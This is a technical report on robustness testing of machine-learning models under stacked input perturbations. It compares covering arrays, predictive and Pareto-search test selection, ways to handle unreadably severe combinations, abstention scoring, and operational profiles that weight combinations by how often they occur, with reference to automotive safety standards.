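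Arif and colleagues advise adding some tests with three perturbations, but this helps only if the tester suspects a higher-order interaction, and there may be no reason to suspect one. The classifier that fails after losing 11 points would pass all 171 tests, and the forest would predict that it never fails.

### Using fewer images instead

The number of model runs is the number of configurations times the number of inputs, and cutting inputs is often easier than cutting configurations. Testing 171 configurations on 10,000 images each takes 1.71 million runs, which is enough to test all 1,296 configurations on about 1,319 images each. No configuration's accuracy would then have to be predicted, and the standard error of each measured accuracy would be at most 1.4 percentage points.

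With a test set of 1,000 inputs, the same trade leaves about 132 inputs per configuration, with a standard error of up to 4.4 points. This is less precise but includes every interaction of three or four perturbations. Arif and colleagues already use part of this idea in their early stopping.

Estimating only the average accuracy over all configurations takes even fewer runs. The tester can assign one randomly chosen configuration to each of 10,000 images, and the resulting average has a standard error of at most half a percentage point. This takes no more runs than testing a single configuration on all the images.

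Prediction makes more sense when each new configuration takes a lot of work to set up. A tester who has to move a real camera, change the lighting and reset a robot would need a long time to get through 1,296 conditions, even with only one trial each.

### Searching for severe but recognisable failures

An engineer can't tell from an average what to repair. A list of the configurations with the lowest accuracy isn't much more useful, because many of them may have damaged the input beyond recognition. *TESTNAV* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores each configuration on both degradation, which is the drop in the model's performance, and input fidelity, which is how closely the perturbed inputs resemble the originals.

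These two goals conflict, since heavier damage usually causes more failures. The search looks for the best compromises, which form the Pareto front. A configuration is on the front if no other is at least as good on both scores and better on one. For example:

| Configuration | Drop in accuracy | Fidelity | On the front? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 points | 0.9 | Yes |
| B | 25 points | 0.7 | Yes |
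| C | 20 points | 0.6 | No, B is better on both |
| D | 40 points | 0.3 | Yes |

TESTNAV looks for the front with NSGA-II, a standard evolutionary algorithm:

1. Test 110 randomly chosen configurations and calculate both scores for each.
2. Create new configurations by mixing the severity levels of two existing ones and changing some levels at random.
3. Test the new configurations that haven't come up before.
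4. Rank old and new together. Configurations that nothing beats on both scores come first, then those that only the first group beats, and so on.
5. Keep the best 110. If only part of a group fits, prefer configurations whose scores are far from their neighbours', so that the search doesn't collect many near-copies of one compromise.
6. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

The researchers tested TESTNAV on CaiT-S36 with small photographs, RoBERTa with pairs of questions, and CodeGen-2B-mono with two sets of programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. All three models are old, but the programming tests combine typing errors, changed capitals, extra spaces and new lines in one prompt, which ReCode had tested separately. Each test set has four perturbations with six levels each, and the researchers ran all 1,296 configurations to find the true front, which contained 12 to 30 configurations,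 depending on the test set and the fidelity metric.

When TESTNAV found the whole front, it had to test between 35.8% and 89.3% of the space, or about 460 to 1,160 configurations. That is a useful saving at the low end of the range but hardly any at the high end. Testing in random order would have to cover 92% to 97% of the space, on average, to find the whole front.

The main comparison scores each method on how early it finds the front. A score near 1 means very early, and random order scores about 0.5. The greedy search moves to the best neighbouring configuration, and the genetic algorithm works like TESTNAV but combines the two goals into a single value. The last column is this report's own calculation, based on the published counts of front members with one, two, three and four active perturbations. It gives the expected score for a tester who runs the configurations with the fewest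 perturbations first.

| Test set and fidelity metric | TESTNAV | Greedy | Genetic | Random | Fewest perturbations first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, SSIM | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| Photographs, KID | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Questions, chrF | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| Questions, BERT-F1 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| HumanEval, chrF | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
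| HumanEval, BERT-F1 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| MBPP, chrF | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| MBPP, BERT-F1 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.76 |

TESTNAV outperforms all three simpler searches in three of the eight comparisons. These results may also overstate how well it works, because the researchers chose its search settings from 64 possibilities based on results on these same test sets.

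Starting with the fewest perturbations would have beaten TESTNAV in six of the eight. By Arif and colleagues' own counts, 54% of the front members have only one or two active perturbations, although such configurations make up just 13% of the space. They nevertheless dismiss fixed orders of this kind as ineffective, because fidelity doesn't fall steadily as perturbations are added. However, starting with the fewest leaves all the configurations with four perturbations until the end, so it would usually take longer than TESTNAV to find the last few members of the front.

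Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. A version of the search that optimized only for fidelity, regardless of whether the model failed, scored between 0.61 and 0.77, and its best score was higher than any of TESTNAV's. A search for degradation alone scored only 0.19 to 0.38. Many configurations on the front are evidently mild and leave the input almost intact. Some of these may cause very few failures, so an engineer would still have to decide which part of the front is worth repairing.

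### Matching the strategy to the purpose

For finding faults, a covering array is the best of the three strategies, because it needs few tests and most of them combine several perturbations. A pairwise array can still miss a three-way interaction. For example, if a model fails only when the first two perturbations are at level 5 and the third is at level 3, none of the 37 tests in the array above includes that combination. The three-way array is certain to include it, and has 216 tests, only 45 more than TestifAI uses. A failing test doesn't show which perturbations caused the failure, so the tester should also run the 20 configurations with a single perturbation and then simplify the tests that fail.

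Testing random configurations is a simpler and more trustworthy way to estimate average accuracy than training a forest on pairs. TestifAI is useful when each configuration takes a lot of work to set up and the tester wants a rough estimate for every one. It can't detect an interaction that needs three perturbations, because its tests combine at most two.

A search with two goals is the right kind of tool for listing failures worth repairing, although the evidence for TESTNAV's method is weak. It seems sensible to run all the configurations with one or two perturbations first and then search among the rest. Whether a search finds a three-way failure depends on how many configurations the failure affects. Six configurations contain the combination of levels 5, 5 and 3, and TESTNAV's first 110 random tests would include at least one of them about 41% of the time. If they don't, the search has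 nothing to guide it, because the neighbouring configurations look normal. It would easily find failures in the classifier that fails after losing 11 points, since almost half of the configurations fail.

With only 1,296 configurations and a model that takes little compute to run, a tester may not need any of these strategies at first. Testing every configuration on just 100 images takes 129,600 runs, about 1% of the number in the full test. The standard error of each accuracy estimate is then at most 5 percentage points, small enough to notice a three-way interaction that halves the accuracy. Some configurations will look bad by chance, so the tester should rerun the worst ones on new images.

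## Should very severe combinations be left out of a benchmark?

A model often does worst on the configurations that damage the input most. If blur, noise and glare have turned a photograph of a dog into a grey smear, a wrong answer reveals little about the model, so a tester may want to drop that configuration. But a car can drive into fog thick enough to hide the road, and its designers need to know what the software does then.

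### Four meanings of "too severe"

People who call a test condition too severe may mean any of four things:

- The input no longer contains enough information to recover the label. If heavy blur turns a 3 and an 8 into the same blob, nobody can do better than guess.
- People can't recognise the input, although a program might.
- The condition is rare in use.
- The condition lies outside the system's operational design domain, the conditions in which its makers intend it to work.

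A severe combination can be outside a system's working conditions, be rare, or hide what the system needs to detect, and one of these can be true without the others. The rain that stopped the shuttle service mentioned earlier was outside the shuttle's working conditions, but rain that heavy isn't rare, and a pedestrian usually remains visible in it. Hail in bright sunshine is rare, but it leaves the pedestrian visible too.

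A severe combination makes an accuracy score meaningless only if the input no longer supports its original label, because the tester is then marking answers against something the input doesn't show. A condition can be given less weight if it is rare, but it shouldn't be deleted just because it is rare. For a condition outside the operational design domain, the test should instead be whether the system notices that it has left the domain.

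Whether a test case is valid also depends on the system under test. In thick fog, a camera image may contain no trace of a pedestrian standing on the road. It is unfair to mark an image classifier wrong for missing that pedestrian, but a self-driving car that hits the pedestrian has still failed.

### The case for leaving them out

Mu and Gilmer (2019), in *MNIST-C*, required that a person still be able to see the original digit in each corrupted image, and they checked this by looking at the images. A small network got 99.2% of clean digits right and 91.2% of corrupted ones, and most of its errors were on images that people find easy. Those errors are good evidence of weaknesses in the network because the digits were still recognizable.

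The rule covers only one corruption at a time. To build TestifAI's digit test, Arif and colleagues used the MNIST-C software to combine four corruptions. Corruptions that each leave a digit readable can make it unreadable when combined, so a combined test needs its own readability check.

Mu and Gilmer also tuned the severities to expose weaknesses in the networks of the time. Their benchmark therefore contains changes that people tolerate but those networks didn't. It probably overstates how far the networks lagged behind people on readable digits in general.

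Even changes that look mild can make a label invalid. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) studied adversarial images, in which an attack alters each pixel slightly to fool a classifier. Their best classifier correctly labelled 73.7% of 10,000 attacked CIFAR-10 images. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then tried to label the 2,629 images it got wrong. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence.

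By this rule, 727 of the images were invalid. In 39% of those, the attack had made most of the people see the same wrong object as the classifier did. Removing all 727 raised the classifier's score to 79.5%. Ordinary blur and noise are less likely to create a convincing picture of the wrong object, because nobody has optimised them to do so, but they can hide the right one.

Unreadable inputs also shrink the differences between models' average scores. Suppose the 625 configurations that combine all four perturbations are unreadable, and every model gets 10% right on them by guessing. A model with 90% accuracy on the other 671 configurations would average 51%, and one with 80% would average 46%, so the gap between them would fall from 10 points to about 5. The unreadable configurations would also take up almost half of the model runs.

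The score of a model that has lost all useful information may be well above chance, however. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, also ran models on questions about pictures with the pictures removed. On MMMU-Pro, a test with ten options per question, Qwen3-VL-4B scored 31.5% with clean pictures and 24.4% with none, because it could answer some questions from the text alone. They therefore measure a loss against what the picture contributed:

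relative corruption error = (clean accuracy − corrupted accuracy) / (clean accuracy − accuracy without the picture)

A value of 100% means that the corrupted picture helps the model no more than having no picture. For Qwen3-VL-4B, two severe distortions on MMMU-Pro exceeded 100%. This measure is a good way to find conditions that no longer test a model's vision, but it can't establish that the correct answer can't be recovered from the picture, because another model or a person might still be able to use it.

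### The case for keeping them

Severe conditions occur, and a model's results in mild conditions may not predict its results in severe ones. In the Beijing recordings described earlier, the camera-only detector did far worse in moderate snow than in light snow. The invented classifier in the last section failed only when at least three perturbations were combined. A benchmark without severe combinations would have missed both problems.

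A system can also respond well to an unreadable input by abstaining, or declining to answer. *ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests something close to this. It uses more than 13,000 multiple-choice test questions and real recordings from a car with a camera, lidar and radar, made in normal weather, rain, sleet, snow and fog.

Some of the questions ask whether a given sensor can observe an object fully, partly or not at all. This is a clever way to keep severe inputs, because an image that no longer supports the label "car" can still support the label "not observable". GPT-5 answered 43.6% of these questions correctly and Gemini 3.1 Pro 54.5%. (Gemini's score may be flattering, since the researchers used the same model to refine the observability labels and the questions before people checked them.)

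Other questions ask for a safe fallback action when visibility is poor:

| Model | Fallback action | Identifying the risk | Judging whether a path is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.2% | 53.3% | 54.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.8% | 68.3% | 72.3% |

Yan and colleagues conclude that models know they should be cautious but don't fully understand what is risky. The high fallback scores may show even less than that, because if the cautious option is nearly always right, a model that always chooses it will score close to 100% regardless of the scene. A fair test of caution would include clear scenes in which slowing down is the wrong answer.

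ObsDriveBench therefore scores whether a model chooses a cautious action, but it gives no credit for declining to answer. The reported results are accuracies on questions that each have one correct option.

### Severity levels don't show where to stop

Saxena and colleagues provide good evidence against the simplest exclusion rule, which is to drop everything above a certain severity level. They applied 42 distortions at low, middle and high severity, one at a time, to questions from MMBench, a test that depends heavily on the pictures. Averaged over nine open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, darkening the pictures at high severity lowered accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points. Glass blur, which imitates frosted glass, lowered it by 8.1 points at low severity. A benchmark that dropped the high level would therefore exclude the darkened pictures but keep the low-severity glass blur,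 which reduced accuracy more.

Glass blur did the most harm at low severity, less at middle severity, and the least at high severity. Saxena and colleagues treat such reversals as real model behaviour rather than chance because they fixed the random seeds. Fixed seeds remove the randomness in the distortion but not in the choice of questions, so with 869 MMBench questions, some small reversals could still be due to chance. The glass-blur settings may also not get stronger from level to level, which would be worth checking.

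Turning the pictures upside down lowered scores by 10.3 points, a larger drop than 39 of the 42 distortions caused at high severity. The flip removes no information from a photograph, but it changes the right answer if a question asks which of two objects is on top. Part of such a drop could therefore come from invalid labels, even though the pictures are clear.

Excluding combinations whose severity levels add up to a high total may not separate valid images from invalid ones. Arif and colleagues examined this sum in TestifAI's test sets. The configuration (1, 1, 3, 5) has a sum of 10, and the example image they show for it looks valid. Another configuration has the same sum with only three perturbations, but they judge its image to be probably invalid. A limit on the sum would have to keep both configurations or drop both.

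### What a fidelity score measures

Arif and colleagues distinguish the two configurations with Kernel Inception Distance, or KID. Like FID, it compares the features of two sets of images, here one clean and one perturbed:

KID = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

x and x′ are the features of two clean images, y and y′ are those of two perturbed images, and k is a measure of how similar two lists of features are. If the perturbed images resemble the clean ones as closely as the clean ones resemble each other, KID is about zero. The configuration that looked valid scored 0.043, and the one that didn't scored 0.088.

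After inspecting images from this test set, Arif and colleagues suggest that configurations with a KID up to about 0.06 are generally valid. Some configurations scored that low even with severity sums as high as 14, out of a possible 20. The KID cutoff seems a better guide than the severity sum, but it rests on the researchers' own judgement of the images, not on a measurement of how often people can recognise what they show.

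The cut-off also fails in some cases. In another of their test sets, recognisable and unrecognisable images had equal KID scores. Near the boundary, some images with higher scores were easier to identify than others with lower scores.

KID gives a whole set of images one score, even when a configuration leaves large objects clear but wipes out small ones. Dropping that configuration removes valid images from the benchmark, and keeping it leaves invalid ones in.

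TestifAI can also predict these scores for complicated configurations from simpler ones, as it does with accuracy. The average error was near zero for three of the five test sets and about 0.1 for the other two. An error of 0.1 is larger than the suggested cut-off, so a filter that relied on such poor predictions would be useless. Measuring KID directly is safer and doesn't require running the model under test.

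Arif and colleagues keep severe configurations and attach an accuracy and a quality score to each, so that a user can, for example, leave out those with a KID above 0.06. This is sensible, since several strong effects can occur together in practice and the acceptable limit depends on the application. But it leaves the hardest decision, where to put the cut-off, to a user who may know less about KID than the researchers do.

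### Different metrics favour different combinations

The choice of fidelity metric can change which combinations a tester keeps. TESTNAV searches for configurations that lower accuracy while preserving fidelity, and Arif and colleagues repeated its selection with a second metric on each test set. They used KID and SSIM for photographs. SSIM compares the brightness, contrast and local pattern of each perturbed image with its original. They used chrF and BERT-F1 for text and code. chrF compares short strings of characters, and BERT-F1 compares a language model's representations of the words. The table shows how many perturbations the selected configurations combine.

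| Test set | Metric | One | Two | Three | Four | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | SSIM | 9 | 12 | 4 | 2 | 27 |
| Photographs | KID | 4 | 7 | 14 | 2 | 27 |
| Questions | chrF | 2 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 13 |
| Questions | BERT-F1 | 2 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| HumanEval | chrF | 2 | 3 | 12 | 3 | 20 |
| HumanEval | BERT-F1 | 3 | 9 | 5 | 0 | 17 |
| MBPP | chrF | 1 | 5 | 13 | 5 | 24 |
| MBPP | BERT-F1 | 7 | 12 | 5 | 6 | 30 |

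For photographs, SSIM and KID each select 27 configurations, but only 4 of those selected by SSIM combine three perturbations, compared with 14 of those selected by KID. At least 10 of the 27 therefore change with the metric. There is a similar difference for the programming tests, while the two metrics give nearly the same result for the questions.

The selection also depends on how much accuracy the model lost, so these aren't lists of valid configurations. But the model, the images and the accuracy scores were the same for both lists, so the difference between them comes from the metric. One possible reason is that blur smooths away noise. This could bring the features of the whole set closer to those of clean photographs, even though each picture has moved further from its original.

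Neither kind of metric measures validity. Turning a photograph of a dog upside down gives it a low SSIM against the original, but people can still recognize the dog. Changing "safe" to "unsafe" in a long question leaves almost all the characters unchanged but reverses the meaning. Testers who use a fidelity score to exclude inputs should check that it agrees with human judgement on a sample of those inputs.

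### Using people as the reference

In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) recruited 7,718 people online, showed each image for a fifth of a second, and asked which of 16 categories it belonged to. They collected about 70,000 answers for images with one of 14 corruptions and about 50,000 for clean images.

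They measure the severity of each corrupted image by how much visual information it has lost:

visual change = max(0, 1 − VIF)

Visual information fidelity (VIF) is a score based on a model of human vision. Shen and colleagues use it to compare benchmarks on a scale of visual change, where 0 means no visible damage and 1 means that all the visual information is gone. For the nine ImageNet-C corruptions they tested, the benchmark's images cover only 33% to 59% of this scale. The Gaussian blur images include neither very mild nor very severe damage, and almost none of the Gaussian noise images have a visual change below 0.5.

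For each corruption, people's accuracy fell slowly up to a turning point and then much faster. The turning point differed between corruptions, and for uniform noise it was a visual change of about 0.8. A tester could use such a point as a cut-off, which would have a much clearer meaning than "level 4". However, these data cover single corruptions, not combinations, and VIF doesn't work for geometric changes such as rotation.

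Some networks could still recognise images that most people couldn't. When Gaussian noise raised the visual change above 0.85, the three best of the 21 networks were more accurate than people, so the noise had left enough information to label some of these images. The short viewing time may explain part of the gap, but a benchmark that drops every image people can't recognise would also drop some that a good network can.

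Training a classifier on the distorted images, as in the LAION-C experiment, is another way to check whether they still contain information about their labels. But a poor result doesn't prove that this information is lost, because the training may have been inadequate.

Shen and colleagues also suggest a score that avoids the need for a cut-off. It compares the model with people across the whole range of severity:

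human-relative robustness = 1 − (people's average lead over the model) / (people's average accuracy)

People's lead over the model counts as zero wherever the model does at least as well as they do. Suppose people get 90%, 60% and 20% right at mild, moderate and extreme severity, and a model gets 85%, 40% and 25%. People lead by 5, 20 and 0 points, or 8.3 on average, and their average accuracy is 56.7%, so the model's score is 1 − 8.3/56.7, or 0.85. The model loses nothing at extreme severity, where people also get most answers wrong.

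On glass blur, an ordinary ResNet-50 averaged 46.8% accuracy and scored 0.57 on this measure, which implies that people averaged about 82%. The disadvantage is that a model can score well on images where it often fails, as long as people often fail on them too. That is fair for an image classifier, but a car with lidar and radar should be able to do better than a person looking at a foggy photograph.

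### What to do with severe cases

A benchmark can treat severe combinations in at least four ways, and each can bias the results.

| Choice | Likely bias |
|---|---|
| Drop them | Readable images disappear with the unreadable ones, and the model looks safer in bad conditions than it is |
| Keep and flag them | The overall average still includes unreadable inputs, and users can choose whichever cut-off gives the result they want |
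| Report them separately | The main score depends on where the tester draws the line, and readers may ignore the second score |
| Score abstention | The ranking depends on the penalty for wrong answers, and too many unreadable inputs favour a system that never answers |

Dropping cases after seeing the model's results adds a further bias. Bartoldson and colleagues looked for invalid images only among those their classifier got wrong, so removing them could only raise its score. If the same proportion of the correctly classified images had been invalid, removing those as well would have brought the score back to 73.7%. The proportion among correctly classified images is probably lower, because an attack that makes an image unreadable usually also causes a misclassification. The size of the correction is therefore uncertain, but checking a sample of the correctly classified images would help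 to estimate it.

The bias can also change a comparison between models. Suppose 20 of 100 images are unreadable. Models A and B each get 60 of the 80 readable images right. Each also gets 5 unreadable images right by luck, but not the same 5. Both score 65% overall and 75% on the readable images alone. But if the tester checks only A's errors and removes the 15 unreadable images among them, A scores 65 out of 85, or 76%. B loses its 5 lucky answers and scores 60 out of 85, or 71%.

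To avoid this, the tester should set the exclusion rule before running any model and apply it to every image, whether the models get it right or wrong. People should label the finished images without seeing the originals. This is feasible even for combinations, since showing 20 images from each of 1,296 configurations to three people takes 77,760 answers, roughly as many as Shen and colleagues collected for corrupted images. The tester could then report human accuracy for each configuration beside the model's, though with 20 images the human figure is only a rough estimate.

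Flagging very severe combinations and also reporting their results separately seems the best default for a general benchmark. This keeps all the data, and a reader who disagrees with the cut-off can recalculate the score. Dropping inputs makes sense only when the correct label clearly can't be determined from them any more, and the benchmark's documentation should state how many were dropped.

For a system that can hand over control or ask for another picture, scoring abstention is better still. One rule gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −4 for a wrong answer. Answering then raises the expected score only if the system has more than an 80% chance of being right. On a test with 60 readable and 40 unreadable images, a system that always answers might get 54 of the readable images and 4 of the unreadable ones right, for an accuracy of 58% but a score of 58 − 4 × 42 = −110.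 A more cautious system might get 50 right and 2 wrong and abstain on the other 48. Its accuracy is only 50%, but its score is 50 − 4 × 2 = 42.

The penalty should reflect how much harm errors and abstentions cause in use. A photo-sorting program can leave a picture unlabelled with almost no harm, but a car that stops on a motorway whenever its camera view is unclear creates a new danger. A test for such a car would have to deduct points for unnecessary stops and include enough clear scenes to detect them.

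## How should a report state how likely each combination is?

A score that penalises wrong answers fairly can still mislead if it gives a rare combination the same weight as an everyday one. Hendrycks and Dietterich allow for this in their definition of corruption robustness, which is an expected value:

corruption robustness = Σ P(c) × (accuracy under corruption c)

P(c) approximates how often corruption c occurs in the world. The benchmark score, mCE, instead weights the 15 corruptions equally and gives no weight to clean images or combinations of corruptions.

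Equal weights are also an assumption about how often each combination occurs, even though they look neutral. Averaging accuracy over all 1,296 configurations of four perturbations assumes that 48% of images have all four and only one in 1,296 is clean.

### The operational profile

Software engineers have long used an operational profile to make tests resemble real use. It lists each operation a system performs and its probability. *The Operational Profile* (Musa, 1996) dates the idea to 1987, and researchers who apply it to neural networks usually cite an article Musa published in 1993.

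John Musa's *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, on StickyMinds, gives an example based on a call-forwarding service at AT&T. Of the 500 test cases, 85 (17%) were for handling fax calls, in line with that operation's share of use. During the tests, a program chooses operations at random in proportion to how often they are used, with adjustments for critical ones.

When a model faces combined shifts, each entry in the profile is a configuration and needs a joint probability, which is how often its shifts are present at the same time. Musa reassures engineers that occurrence rates are usually easy to find, for example from an earlier release or the business case for the product, and that a profile with errors is far better than none. A telephone company can count its fax calls, but there is no record of how often a lens is dirty in the rain unless someone has arranged to keep one.

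### Rain on a dirty lens

Suppose it rains during 10% of a car's driving and the camera lens is dirty during 5%. If the two are independent, they coincide 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5% of the time. But tires throw up mud on wet roads, so the lens might be dirty during 30% of rainy driving. The two would then coincide 3% of the time, six times as often.

| Condition | Accuracy | Frequency if independent | Frequency if the lens is dirty in 30% of rain |
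|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 95% | 85.5% | 88.0% |
| Rain only | 85% | 9.5% | 7.0% |
| Dirty lens only | 80% | 4.5% | 2.0% |
| Both | 50% | 0.5% | 3.0% |
| Expected accuracy | | 93.15% | 92.65% |
| Share of all errors that occur with both | | 4% | 20% |

The equal-weight average is 77.5%, which would be right for a car that drove in rain half the time and, independently, had a dirty lens half the time.

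The expected accuracy falls by only half a point when the joint frequency rises sixfold, and the reason is simple. Rain and dirt are as common as before, so every extra moment with both means one fewer with rain alone, one fewer with dirt alone, and one more with neither. The change in expected accuracy is therefore

(change in joint frequency) × (measured accuracy with both − additive prediction).

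Here the additive rule predicts an accuracy of 85 + 80 − 95 = 70%. The measured accuracy is 50%, which is 20 points lower, so the result is 0.025 × (−20) = −0.5 points. The additive rule is the right one for this purpose because, if the measured accuracy matched its prediction, the overall score would be the same however often rain and dirt coincided. It is still a poor default for judging interactions.

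A tester can also calculate limits without data on how often the two conditions occur together. The joint frequency must be between zero and 5%, the frequency of the rarer condition. This keeps expected accuracy within a narrow range, from 92.25% to 93.25%, but the share of errors that occur when both conditions are present could be anywhere from zero to 32%.

So Musa's reassurance is convincing for the overall score in this example, but much less so for an engineer deciding what to repair, because a wrong joint frequency could make a major source of errors look negligible.

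### Applying a profile to neural networks

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, combined an operational profile with tests of small changes to the input. They estimate the probability that a classifier gets its next random input wrong:

1. Divide the space of possible inputs into small cells. Each cell is narrower than the smallest gap between two data points with different labels, so it should contain only one correct label.
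2. Estimate the probability that the next input will fall in each cell, from how densely the collected data lie there.
3. Give each cell its correct label. If the cell contains labelled data, use their label. If it is empty, run the classifier on random points in the cell and take the majority answer.
4. Draw random points from each cell and record how often the classifier gets them wrong. If a cell contains data with conflicting labels, count it as always wrong.
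5. Multiply each cell's error rate by its probability and add up the results.
6. Use the random variation in steps 2 and 4 to calculate an upper limit on the total.

Each input in their main example has only two numbers, so it is a point in a square, which they divided into 62,500 cells. For images, they first used another network to compress each picture to 8 or 16 numbers, then tested only the most probable cells. The table includes their results for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

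| Data | Ordinary test error | Average over cells, equal weights | Weighted by the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a square | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| MNIST | 2.35% | 10.66% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23.81% | 23.44% |

Weighting raised the estimated error by almost two thirds for the points in the square, because most of the mistakes were near the middle, where the data were dense. It cut the estimate by about two thirds for MNIST and hardly changed it for CIFAR-10. A tester therefore can't assume that equal weights will overestimate the error rather than underestimate it.

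But the first estimate is probably too low. Zhao and colleagues assume that their data are a random sample of actual use. If so, the ordinary test error of 1.80% already estimates the quantity they want, and their figure is only about a quarter of that. Step 3 is probably the cause. If a classifier is wrong throughout an empty cell, the majority answer is wrong too, and the cell counts as free of errors. The method's upper limit, at 97.5% confidence, is also 0.49%, so it doesn't reveal the problem. The limit accounts for random variation but not for mistaken labels or unrepresentative data.

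The approach works better for stacked perturbations, where each configuration can serve as a cell. As long as the image is still valid after the perturbations are combined, it keeps the clean image's label, so the label doesn't have to be inferred from the classifier's predictions.

Zhao and colleagues also suggest assuming that the classifier always fails in untested cells. Suppose the tested configurations make up 99% of use, and the model's average accuracy on them is 93%. Its overall accuracy is 92.07% if it fails on everything else and 93.07% if it gets everything else right. The report can state both figures, so the tester doesn't have to guess how the model would do on the remaining 1%.

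### Where joint frequencies come from

Zhao and colleagues point out that unlabelled data are enough for a profile, because it needs only counts of conditions. They suggest using simulations, expert judgement and records from earlier products. Training data are usually a bad source, because developers often balance them so that the model learns every category well.

For a car, the best source is a fleet log that records weather and lens condition at the same moment. Suppose a log covers 2,000 separate trips. It rained on 200 of them, and the lens was dirty on 60 of those 200. The estimated chance of a dirty lens in the rain is 30%, with a 95% interval from about 24% to 37%.

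Such logs omit trips that didn't take place, a bias that matters especially for severe combinations. If the operator cancels the service in heavy rain, the combination of heavy rain and a dirty lens will almost never appear in the log. That frequency is correct for the service as it runs now, but not if the operator later relaxes the rule. Test fleets may also have staff who clean the lenses every morning, while a private owner might leave mud on them for weeks.

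Weather records go back much further and include storms that a new fleet hasn't encountered yet. But they cover hours at a weather station rather than kilometres on a road, and people may drive less in snow. They also contain no information about the camera. A tester can estimate the chance of a dirty lens in rain from a smaller study, such as an inspection of a few hundred cars on rainy days, and multiply it by the frequency of rain in the weather records. This avoids assuming that rain and dirty lenses are independent, and it doesn't require years of joint data.

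Sensor fault logs have time stamps, so an engineer can match them with the weather, but they include only the faults that the system detected. If the software misclassifies a misted lens as fog, the log will omit the fault. Repair records have a similar gap, since an owner may wipe a lens clean without reporting the problem.

For a language model, a sample of real user messages shows how often typing errors and second-language phrasing occur together, which can't be worked out by multiplying their separate rates. But users who allow a company to analyse their messages may differ from those who refuse, and people who received bad answers may have stopped writing. Someone who retypes a misunderstood question three times appears in the sample three times. The program that labels the messages can also make the two conditions seem to occur together more often than they do, for instance by counting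 a missing letter at the end of a verb as both a typing error and a grammatical one.

All these frequencies can change. Zhao and colleagues propose updating the profile while the system is in use and watching for sudden changes. A report should at least include where and when the data were collected.

### Combinations that nobody has observed

A National Academies text on software testing requires that a description of how software is used include infrequent and exceptional cases as well as typical ones. An exceptional combination may be missing from a log, but this doesn't mean its probability is zero.

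If a combination didn't occur in n independent trips, the 95% upper limit on its probability is

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If none of the 2,000 trips had hail and a dirty lens together, the combination could still occur on up to 0.15% of trips. Even if the model always failed in those conditions, they would add at most 0.15 percentage points to its overall error rate. Showing that the combination occurs on fewer than one trip in 100,000 would take about 300,000 trips without it.

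The n samples must be independent, and frames from one video are not. If each of the 2,000 trips lasts half an hour, a camera taking ten frames a second records 36 million frames. Using that number for n would put the limit at about one in 12 million, which is far too low because the fleet may have driven through only a few dozen separate storms. When many cars meet the same storm, even their trips are not independent, and the tester should count days or storms instead.

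A combination can't be more common than its rarest part, which gives another limit that requires no joint observations. If weather records show hail during 0.05% of driving, then hail and a dirty lens can't occur together in more than 0.05% of driving, however strongly the two are connected. The tester can use whichever limit is lower.

Neither limit works well for a long list of missing combinations. If 1,000 of them each have an upper limit of 0.15%, the limits add up to 150%. Treating "anything not in the log" as a single event that occurred zero times in 2,000 trips is also a mistake, because the log itself determined which combinations belong in that group. For example, if there were 10,000 equally likely combinations, a log of 2,000 trips would miss most of them, and the next trip would have about an 82% chance of bringing one that isn't in the log.

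The Good–Turing estimate handles this case by dividing the number of combinations seen exactly once by the number of trips. In the example, about 1,640 combinations would appear exactly once in 2,000 trips, which gives an estimate of 82%. If a real log has 20 combinations that appear exactly once in 2,000 trips, about 1% of future trips will involve a new combination. The tester can assume the worst possible accuracy for this 1%, as Zhao and colleagues do for untested cells.

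### What safety standards ask for

Car makers already have to consider how often dangerous situations arise. The relevant part of ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), includes requirements for hazard analysis and risk assessment, but it doesn't address how well a system performs when everything is working normally.

According to the consultancy Kugler Maag, analysts rate each hazardous event by the severity of possible injuries, by exposure (how often the driving situation arises), and by whether someone can still prevent the injury. A hazardous event combines a failure with a situation, as in the firm's example of headlights that go out on a dark, winding road. But exposure describes only how common the situation is. If rain makes a camera fault more likely, the exposure rating for rain doesn't reflect that, so the analyst has to account for it separately.

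Dependence can also change a rating that uses broad classes. Suppose one exposure class covers situations that make up less than 1% of driving and the next covers 1% to 10%. If rain and a dirty lens are independent, they occur together 0.5% of the time and the combination belongs in the lower class, but if they coincide 3% of the time, it belongs in the higher one.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), also known as ISO 21448, covers hazards caused by a system's inadequate specification or performance, such as a working camera missing a pedestrian in heavy rain. The scope statement of the Swedish edition, ISO's *Vägfordon — Säkerhet i den avsedda funktionaliteten* (2022), excludes faults covered by ISO 26262. This makes sense for single problems, but a camera that drops frames because of an electronic fault while it is raining involves both standards. One team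 could analyse the fault and another the rain without either estimating how often the two occur together.

ISO 34503, from 2023, helps developers specify an operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is designed to operate, but a list of permitted conditions doesn't show how likely they are. It may also leave unclear whether a car specified for rain up to a certain intensity and for a certain amount of dirt on its lens has to cope with both limits at once.

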